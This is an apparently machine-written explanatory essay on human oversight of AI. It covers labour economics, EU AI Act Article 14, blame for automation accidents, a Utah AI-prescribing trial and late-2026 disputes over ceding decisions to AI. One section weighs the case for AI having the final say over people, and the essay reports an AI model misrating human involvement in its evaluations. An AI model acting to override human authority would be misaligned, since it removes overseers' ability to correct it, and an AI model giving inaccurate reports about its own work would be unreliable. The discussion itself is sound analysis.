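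People's judgment of AI's work can also vary with how the AI is described. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. At that rate, a reviewer who catches 60 of 100 errors in work labelled as a chatbot's would catch about 49 if the same work were labelled as an AI employee's.

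Weston and Foerster concede that AI will eventually surpass people by a large margin on every measure of task performance. Their case for collaboration applies to the period before then, when people and AI still have different strengths. They also expect successful collaboration to produce a system that can improve itself. By then, their first reason for including people, that AI is not yet mature enough to do the research alone, would no longer apply. The partnership they describe would be temporary, like the centaur phase that Dario Amodei of Anthropic sees in software. They still hope people will always be a necessary part of decisions.

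A defender could give up the claim that people are better and return to Simon's weaker one, that they are relatively better. People would then keep the job, but the price of computing would limit their pay. If a computer handles grievances ten times as fast as an executive, and equally well, an hour of its time replaces ten hours of the executive's. When computing costs £1,000 an hour, the company saves money by employing an executive at any hourly wage below £100. When computing costs £5 an hour, the wage has to be below 50p. Simon wrote when computers were scarce and expensive, so it made sense to reserve them for what they did best. Comparative advantage still holds when computers are cheap, but the work it leaves to people may pay too little to live on.

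### Is chess a misleading guide?

Chess is the obvious counterexample to the first premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person working with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, because chess rewards long, fast calculation, which people do poorly. They think most work doesn't reward such calculation. When a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

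They also think that in many fields nobody can do much better than people already do, because chance limits everyone. The keynote's example is the weather a year ahead, which no amount of intelligence could predict precisely. They apply this idea to AI in two of their predictions, one about forecasting political events and one about persuasion.

Speed explains part of what happened in chess. The organisers of the freestyle tournaments returned to slower games in 2006 so that people could contribute more. But correspondence players now have days for each move and still seem to add little, which suggests that people won't necessarily keep a useful role in a task just because it is slow. This evidence doesn't refute the explanation, because engines can use those days too, and so many games are drawn that small human contributions are hard to see.

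*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, offers examples from outside games. People had predicted protein structures with about 40 per cent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. In both fields, people were far from the limit of what was possible, and speed was not the main obstacle.

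All these examples, like chess, have answers that someone can check, so the keynote's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work fits the record better than the essay's distinction between fast and slow work. Chess may also mislead because its rules fix the goal and decide the result, so the two jobs that the first premise reserves for people hardly exist there. The failure of centaurs shows that people can lose their role in choosing moves, but it does not show whether they would lose their role in deciding which game to play.

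Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that AI is not more intelligent, in any meaningful way, than people who can use AI themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. The objection is a good one, since a person can match a chess engine just by copying its moves. What matters for employment is whether the pair does better than the AI alone. Narayanan does make that comparison in his keynote, where he describes a race between people with AI and AI acting alone. He says people can make sure they win, but expects this to take effort, in policy and politics as well as skill.

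### What poor supervision costs

Some evidence supports the second premise. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured the reliability of models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team counted an agent as reliable if it gave consistent results, coped with small changes in its surroundings, could tell whether it had succeeded, and failed in ways that people could repair.

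Consistency matters because two agents with the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. If an agent succeeds on the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, a company can give it those 70 without checking its work. If it instead has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any task, someone has to check all 100. The keynote calls this second agent "pretty useless" for deployment, which is too harsh when checking is easy. If a quick test shows whether an attempt worked, and failures are independent, three attempts at each task will solve about 97 in 100. Retrying doesn't help the first agent, because it fails on the same 30 tasks every time.

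Narayanan and Kapoor also point to driverless cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the field in safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its driverless unit, which had a reputation for lax safety. They think poor safety helped to cause both failures. The comparison covers only four companies, and one of them, Tesla, was aggressive but still in business.

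How much a company gains from supervising an AI agent depends on who bears the loss from its errors. Suppose reviewing a task takes an hour and costs £50, the agent makes a serious error in one task in ten, and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors. Review then prevents an error in 6 tasks out of 100, so it pays if an error costs more than about £830. If the agent errs in only one task in 100, an error has to cost more than about £8,300. If customers bear nine-tenths of the loss, review saves the company money only when the total loss from an error is more than ten times those figures.

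*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges this problem. It lists industries that cut corners on safety while others suffered the consequences, including American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators, and calls for regulation to correct it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that companies racing to build the strongest model may accept errors in exchange for speed. So the premise holds where mistakes are frequent and hurt the company that makes them. Elsewhere it is more an argument for regulating markets than a prediction about them.

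They also argue against having a person approve every step, because reviewing each action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses to a competitor with a less safe system. But if a less safe system can win, the market does not always punish weak supervision. They can answer that approving every step is an extreme and wasteful form of oversight, and that audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs give better protection at lower cost. This is plausible and fits what users of coding agents do in practice. However, it also means that good supervision takes fewer hours of human work, which is a problem for the fourth premise.

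### Handing the supervision to AI

Better supervision would create no jobs if AI could also do the supervising. Narayanan argues in the keynote that evaluation is hard to automate because each new capability needs testing in every field where someone might use it, such as law or journalism, and people have to decide what a good result would be in each. Narayanan also warns that researchers who automate the reviewing of scientific papers would give AI systems control over the direction of research.

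Keeping people involved also has a practical purpose, because an AI checker may share the weaknesses of the AI it checks, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data.

Yet Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend using language models to judge whether proposed actions are safe, and using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. OpenAI already has automated investigators that examine possible problems before people see them. So companies can and do hand some of the supervision to AI. If an AI checker reads 1,000 pieces of work and passes 50 doubtful ones to a person, that person is still in charge of the process but reads a twentieth as much.

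A narrower premise would be that people cannot hand over all of the checking. Someone has to decide what the checker should look for, test whether it works and handle the cases it refers to a person. Frank Knight, an economist whom Langlois quotes, similarly argued in 1921 that a factory machine tender's job may look mechanical but almost always requires some judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies will always be tempted to remove people from longer and longer stretches of work, but that the loss of control will make this risky enough to deter them. How well the risk deters companies depends on how visible it is. A company that has automated one more step without an accident may conclude that the next is safe too.

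Some of the resistance is moral. The keynote says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would be a disaster for dignity and democracy, even if the AI did what its makers intended. That gives people a reason to refuse to hand over supervision, but it doesn't show that they couldn't hand it over, or that a company would refuse when its competitors had accepted.

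### Eight tasks a day

Suppose a task used to take a person eight hours, and with an agent it takes one hour to give the instructions and review the result. One person can now handle eight tasks a day instead of one. If customers want no more than before, a company with 100 such workers needs only 12 or 13. It keeps all 100 only if demand grows eightfold.

If a task once took T hours of human time and now takes h, and demand grows by a factor D, then

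new employment ÷ old employment = D × h / T

The table takes T as eight hours and shows how many jobs remain for every 100 that existed before.

| Human time per task | Tasks per person per day | Jobs if demand doubles | Jobs if demand grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 25 | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 13 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 4 | 17 |

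Human time per task depends on how often the agent fails. If the person has to redo one task in five by hand, the average is 1 hour plus a fifth of 8 hours, or 2.6 hours, and one person handles about three tasks a day. If only one task in 50 has to be redone, the average is 1.16 hours and the person handles about seven. Better agents also need less checking. If the hour consists of 15 minutes of instruction and 45 of review, and the manager reviews only one result in ten, the average falls to under 20 minutes, and demand has to grow about 25-fold to keep everyone employed.

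The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension. Unreliable AI keeps people busy, but every improvement in reliability reduces the number of managers each task requires. Because people's attention is limited, few can review carefully for eight hours a day, which slows this reduction but doesn't reverse it.

Lower prices would increase demand, though perhaps not by enough to keep all the jobs. The original task took eight hours at £50 an hour, so it cost £400. With an agent that costs £50 to run, it takes one hour of human work and costs £100 in total. If the price falls in proportion and customers spend the same total as before, they buy four times as many tasks. Each takes an eighth of the human time, so half the jobs disappear. To keep all the jobs, customers would have to buy eight times as many tasks and spend twice as much in total.

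Pin-making shows how far the number of machines per person can rise. Langlois recalls that ten men in Adam Smith's example made about 48,000 pins a day. By Karl Marx's time, one woman or girl could supervise four machines and make almost 600,000, and by 1980 one person supervised 24 machines making about 6 million. Output per person rose more than 1,000-fold, so pin-making would have employed as many people as before only if demand for pins had grown as much.

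Narayanan gives counterexamples. Employment in software has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, although successive waves of tools each made programmers nearly ten times as productive. There are more radiologists now than a decade ago, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that they would almost disappear within five years. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI came close to human quality nearly ten years ago. In each case, people wanted far more of the work once it became cheaper, or the job included things the machine didn't do.

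Bank tellers appear in both accounts. Langlois writes that cash machines reduced their number, while according to the keynote, teller employment grew because banks could afford to open more branches. Both could be right if each branch needed fewer tellers but banks opened enough new branches to make up the difference. The keynote's cases are also all occupations that survived, unlike pin-makers and switchboard operators. Nobody has shown whether managing AI will survive or disappear.

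If the keynote is right about its three layers, though, an eight-hour job would still take 5 hours and 20 minutes even if AI reduced coding time to zero, because the other two-thirds of the work would be unchanged. An engineer could do only 1.5 times as much as before, so demand would have to grow by half, instead of eightfold, to keep the same number of engineers employed. The outlook for jobs would then depend mostly on whether AI remains confined to the middle layer.

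### Simon's other argument, about wages

People who lose one kind of work can take up another, so too few jobs in managing AI need not mean too few jobs. Simon argued in 1965 that new technology should raise wages across the economy. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out the reasoning. Imagine an economy with one product, which people can either consume or use as capital to make more of it. Let w be the wage and r the interest rate. If each unit of output needs a units of labour and b units of capital, and sells for 1, competition makes costs equal the price:

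w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose each unit of output needs 0.5 units of capital and 0.5 units of labour, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Capital costs 0.55 per unit of output, which leaves 0.45 for labour, so the wage is 0.9. Then a new method halves the labour needed to 0.25. If the interest rate stays the same, there is still 0.45 to pay for half as much labour, so the wage doubles to 1.8. A method that saves capital instead also raises wages, because it leaves more of the price for labour.

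Wages can fall if the new method needs more capital and makes capital scarce. Suppose the method needs 0.6 units of capital instead of 0.5, and the rush to adopt it raises the interest rate to 40 per cent. Capital then costs 0.84, which leaves 0.16 for 0.25 units of labour, so the wage drops to 0.64. Simon recognised this exception. The economist Ben Moll, commenting on Digitopoly's account, says that he and two colleagues overturn the result by assuming that savers do not supply unlimited capital at a fixed interest rate.

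Simon's argument also needs the third premise, because it assumes that every method uses some labour. Suppose a new method used none, not even for supervision, and needed 0.8 units of capital for each unit of output. At 10 per cent interest, that output would cost 0.88, so companies would adopt the method and bid up the interest rate to 25 per cent, where it would make no extra profit. People still working by the original method would then pay 0.625 for capital and have 0.375 left for half a unit of labour, so their wage would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. People may share in the gains if they remain necessary somewhere in production, but otherwise they compete with the machines for capital.

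Even where Simon's result holds, it doesn't imply that workers will become managers. They could move into nursing, hairdressing or sales and have nothing to do with AI.

### Code, research and a theorem in 2026

Companies that build AI use it more intensively than most, so their work is an early test of the argument's premises. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, from a securities filing Anthropic made in October, that the company's model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. People chose the problems, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line, much as the argument predicts.

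The volume makes it doubtful that engineers reviewed the code closely. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading them all would take a full eight-hour day at about six seconds a line. Engineers must be relying heavily on automatic checks, AI reviewers or trust, any of which would count against a strict version of the third premise.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the keynote's three layers. If coding was a third of the job and the rest took as long as before, output per engineer could grow by no more than half. Code is a poor measure of output, because an agent may write ten lines where one would do, and much of the extra code may be experiments that engineers throw away. But if the layers describe Anthropic's engineers, and they work the same hours as before, they now spend at most a thirtieth as much time deciding and delivering for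 each line of code.

Research is a harder test of the first premise, because it involves choosing what to try. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. If leading includes deciding what to try next, AI has begun to take over some of the deciding as well as the execution. People still led or shared the lead in nearly three-quarters of the work, and six months of fast growth is too short a record to predict where the growth will stop.

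Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of how much of the work AI had led, so the company had delegated a small piece of evaluation to AI. Models may be poor judges of this. Claude, for example, sometimes counted agents' actions as having human involvement when there had been none.

A mathematical result from December separates the roles more clearly. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes how a team of AI agents, using an internal version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4, proved one case of the conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory about the statistics of objects called class groups. The mathematicians Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra posed the problem in the 1980s, the agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

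Pagano's part fits the first premise, since an expert guided the agents towards a result that mathematicians wanted. The checking does not fit the third premise. A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, which makes it more reliable than a tired referee. People still have to make sure that the program checked the statement they meant to prove, but that can take far less time than reading the proof.

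Few other jobs have a checker as good as number theory's. No program can certify that a purchasing agent chose the right supplier or that a new feature will please customers, so people have more left to judge in those jobs than in number theory, where the remaining work is mostly choosing problems and guiding the search. Mathematicians will not run out of open questions, but universities may not pay for many more people to guide AI agents towards the answers.

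## Final authority, responsibility and the law

Even if AI needs few managers, the law may require a person to approve its decisions or answer for them. Whether that gives people control depends on which of at least three meanings of "control" they have in mind. Authority is the recognised right to decide or overrule. Competence is the ability to decide well. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. A nurse who notices a wrong dose but can't change the order has competence without authority. A parent who pays for a window their child broke takes responsibility for something they did not decide.

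### A signature that improves nothing

Suppose software recommends doses of a blood-thinning drug, and a doctor must sign each one. Of 1,000 recommendations, 970 are right. The doctor sometimes overrules the software, but makes one right dose wrong for every wrong dose they correct, so 970 of the final doses are still right.

The doctor has authority, because no patient gets a dose without the doctor's signature, and responsibility, because a patient who bleeds will complain about the doctor. But the doctor lacks the competence to improve the doses, however much medicine they know. At two minutes each, the signatures take 33 hours and don't make the doses more accurate.

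The hospital could change any of the three separately. If it gave the doctor test results that the software never receives, some of the doctor's corrections would start to help. If it ordered the doctor to sign whatever the software recommended, the doses would be just as accurate, but it would be unfair to blame the doctor for them. The hospital could also take responsibility for the doses itself, since it bought and tested the software, and leave the doctor responsible for things a doctor can check, such as whether this is the right patient. The doctor may also have good reasons to depart from an accurate recommendation. For example, a patient might accept a slightly higher risk of stroke to avoid frequent blood tests.

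Responsibility also has several meanings. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes being a fair target for blame, being able to explain a decision, and having made a decision that reflects one's own values. In one of the paper's cases, taken from Baum and colleagues, a personnel executive called Herbert has the final say on hiring. He rejects an applicant on the advice of accredited software, unaware that it is biased against Black women. Herbert made the decision, but he can explain it only by saying that the software recommended it, and the bias was not his. The doctor who signs an unexplained dose is in much the same position.

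### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

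- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for the systems in Annex I, which are part of products that EU safety law already regulates.

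Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a system can comply with people "on the loop", who monitor it and can intervene. It requires that overseers have the means to overrule the system and the information to do so sensibly. It sets no measure of competence, such as a minimum share of errors an overseer must catch, and it leaves other laws to determine who pays for a mistake.

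The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose the software wrongly matches 100 people and a single reviewer would confirm 20 of the matches. Two equally skilled reviewers who judge independently would both confirm only 4, but if the second tends to follow the first, the number of wrong matches confirmed stays closer to 20. Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer independently confirms 90 per cent of those, both confirm 81 per cent. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most harm.

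### Who gets the blame

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies of this general kind and concluded that they can make matters worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. Governments adopt algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them.
3. So oversight leaves the algorithm's faults largely uncorrected.
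4. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures officials and the public, who may accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected.
5. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the frontline worker who had the last word.

The second premise is true on average but not everywhere, as the experiment on classifying birds showed. Green's remedy allows for this by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public would then review and approve the agency's proposal. Green also accepts that an algorithm should sometimes do most of the deciding. One weakness of advance approval is that the algorithm and the people it is used on may both change afterwards. Someone whose benefits are stopped by mistake also needs an official who can reopen their case that week.

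Article 14 partly addresses the criticism by requiring that overseers stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still sometimes misled by an AI's wrong suggestions.

Elish (2019) names the fifth premise in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as the crumple zone protects the driver.

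Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when the plane needed to descend to regain speed. The controls gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

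French investigators listed the design of the warnings and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun to replace them, though not on this plane. Under an American regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to", the operation of the aircraft. The rule gives the pilot both authority and responsibility, but how well the pilot handles an emergency depends partly on the engineers who designed the cockpit years before.

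At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core and had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. A presidential commission still concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of investigation had traced them to the software, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, when they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

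Elish acknowledges that the pilots and the plant operators made serious mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer. A few well-chosen accidents can't show how often operators take unfair blame, and Elish studied press coverage and public opinion rather than court judgments. Holding the manufacturer responsible for everything would also give operators less reason to stay alert.

### Tracking and tracing

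The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where diplomats adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. A person's presence isn't enough for control. For example, a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks the information and options to control anything. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

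Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and would behave differently if either were different. A system can give the right answer without meeting this condition. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It did well on similar photographs, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

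Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements.

For the software that recommends doses, tracking would mean that the dose changes when a patient's kidneys fail or the patient refuses regular blood tests. A head pharmacist who has tested the software and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy tracing even if no doctor signs anything, but the signature of a doctor who doesn't understand the software's limits could not. Under this account, a system can be under meaningful control with nobody in the loop, and some systems are not under meaningful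 control even though a person approves every decision.

A decision made under meaningful human control can still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for military advantage meets both conditions for such control, and is guilty for that reason. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track. A patient, a doctor and an insurer may want different things from the same software, and choosing between them is a moral and political question that design guidelines can't settle.

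Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons may not favour any one option. Suppose surgery offers a patient a longer life and radiotherapy offers fewer side effects. A program can take account of every reason on both sides without those reasons making surgery the right recommendation. If it recommends surgery anyway, the doctor can't explain why by pointing to the reasons, which also weakens tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians about decision software, includes a related complaint in its full title, that the AI "only shows me one road". A program could avoid the problem by showing both treatments and leaving the choice to the patient.

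### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which human oversight loosens in stages. An app from the New York start-up Nolla Health analyses photographs of a patient's face, asks about their medical history and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the state set aside its law that only licensed professionals may prescribe. The trial covers adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients. It has three stages:

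1. A physician approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before a pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 400 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks only a sample.

Reports differ on the details of the last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10 per cent.

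The physician is in the loop only for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, a patient may have used the wrong cream for days before anyone notices. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that this is acceptable because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

How small an error rate could each stage detect? Let e be the share of prescriptions that are wrong, c the share of wrong prescriptions that the physician recognises, and n the number reviewed. The chance of finding at least one error is

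1 − (1 − e × c)^n

The table shows the error rate at which this chance reaches 95 per cent, assuming that the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in the last stage and that a physician checks 100 of them.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Physician recognises every error | Physician recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% | 1.2% |
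| Sampling, one month | 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Sampling, one year | 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.42% |

The strictest stage is therefore among the least informative. It protects those 100 patients, but if the app harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be only a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one case among the first 500. A fault that affects a single medicine is harder still to find. If the eight creams and gels come up equally often, the first 100 patients include 12 or 13 for each, and a fault in one of them would have to affect about a fifth of its prescriptions for doctors to be reasonably sure of seeing it. An earlier Utah trial, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, handles this better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 per cent.

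A monthly sample of 100 is also too small to show reliably that an app has got worse. Suppose the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, and the state investigates whenever a sample contains four or more errors. The state would miss the change in 43 per cent of months. If the rate had stayed at 2 per cent, it would still investigate in 14 per cent of months.

Nolla must report to the state how often its AI agrees with the reviewing physicians, and must report any harm to patients within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI and physicians agreed in more than 96 per cent of cases in the company's own tests. If they agree on 96 of the first 100 patients, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 98 per cent. Agreement is also an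 imperfect measure of quality, because the physician may be wrong when they disagree, and both work from the same photographs and answers. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients, which could show whether the treatment works.

Every prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. In the sampling stage, that clinician may never see nine out of ten prescriptions. The arrangement could still satisfy tracing if the clinician understands the app's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Otherwise, it comes close to Elish's crumple zone.

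Doctors and the state have also disagreed about who can authorize such trials. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic trial, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board complained that nobody had consulted it. The state kept the trial but removed two drugs. Nolla met the board before starting its own trial, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

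John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards it would need to practise medicine alone. Nolla bases its case for the app on patients' limited access to dermatologists. It estimates that only about 10 per cent of Utahns with acne ever see one, and that those who do wait 61 days on average. If the estimate is right, many of the app's patients would otherwise have had no specialist to decide for them.

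### When the AI decides better

The case for letting AI have the final say is that overruling it produces worse results when its judgments are better than people's. If a hospital knows that its doctors' corrections to an AI do more harm than good, patients are worse off when doctors are allowed to make them. Supporters of human authority have three replies, which concern legitimacy, the correction of mistakes and disagreement about values.

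People may reasonably object to a good decision by someone who had no right to make it. Residents can vote out a council that closes their road, but they cannot vote out an AI system. Judges and central bankers also make binding decisions that voters cannot directly reverse, but elected governments set these officials' powers and can change them. Legitimacy may therefore require humans to have authority over what an AI system is allowed to decide, but not over each decision.

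The argument about mistakes is that an AI system's good record doesn't rule out a hidden fault. Suppose that over ten years an AI ambulance dispatcher would save 1,000 more lives than human dispatchers, but that people with the power to overrule it would lose 50 of those lives by intervening mistakenly. Suppose a hidden fault would kill 2,000 people if nobody could stop the system and 500 if people could. The power to overrule would then save 1,500 lives if the fault existed, so it is worth keeping if the chance of a fault is more than about 1 in 30. The weakness of this reasoning is that the 50 deaths are nearly certain, while nobody has observed the fault, and a cautious person can always imagine one bad enough to justify the power.

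"Better" also depends on an agreed measure. A program that allocates donated kidneys might predict more accurately than any surgeon how long each patient would live with one. To maximise years of life, it would favour the young. More accurate predictions would not persuade someone who thinks the patient who has waited longest should come first, because that person does not dispute the predictions. An AI system might predict what most people would choose after careful thought, but people would still have to agree to be governed by that prediction.

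These replies mostly support human authority over a system's goals and over whether it keeps running. They give much weaker support for having a doctor approve each dose, because everyone agrees on the aim of dosing and the results are easy to measure. But authority over the whole system is useful only while people can exercise it. A hospital that no longer employs anyone able to allocate kidneys has the right to switch off the program that does so, but it would have no one to take over the work.

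### Company leaders and governments in late 2026

The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

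Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction holds in clear cases such as driverless cars, which make life-critical decisions on roads where people still write the traffic laws and can withdraw the cars' licences. It is harder to apply to a system that decides who gets a kidney or a prison sentence, because each decision is a task, but thousands of them together amount to a policy. Wang's and Altman's position also leaves open whether being in charge means approving decisions or only being able to change the system that makes them. The three companies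 compete, so each had a commercial reason to present itself as the defender of human control.

Five days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The compact is still a proposal, and its value will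 depend on whether the checks include any power to stop a system.

After 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text. If they require human control without defining it, a state could comply by having a soldier press a button when prompted. The conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

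## What past expectations tell us about forecasts

Officials writing rules for 2027 and 2028 have to guess how capable AI will be by then and what people will still be doing alongside it. Researchers and executives have made such guesses since the 1950s, often with dates. A forecast can be wrong about capability (what a system can do) or adoption (how widely people use it and what happens to their jobs), and it is often accurate about only one of them.

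| Forecast | Capability | Adoption and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | took 40 years | not part of the forecast |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so stop training them | close on some images, such as mammograms | more radiologists than in 2016 |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code within months | largely right at Anthropic | 20 to 40 per cent in most other businesses in January 2026 |
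| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting political events | about level in July 2026 | not part of the forecast |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: nor at persuading people to act against their own interests | mostly untested | not part of the forecast |

### From chess champions to radiologists

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs together, predicted in a talk to operations researchers that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, unless the rules barred it. They also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem in that time. Deep Blue did beat Kasparov in 1997, but this took four times as long as they had predicted.

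Such optimism was common. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, hoped for significant progress from a "2-month, 10-man" effort. They suggest the organisers were too optimistic because software seemed to be the only step left once engineers had built programmable machines, when in fact many steps remained.

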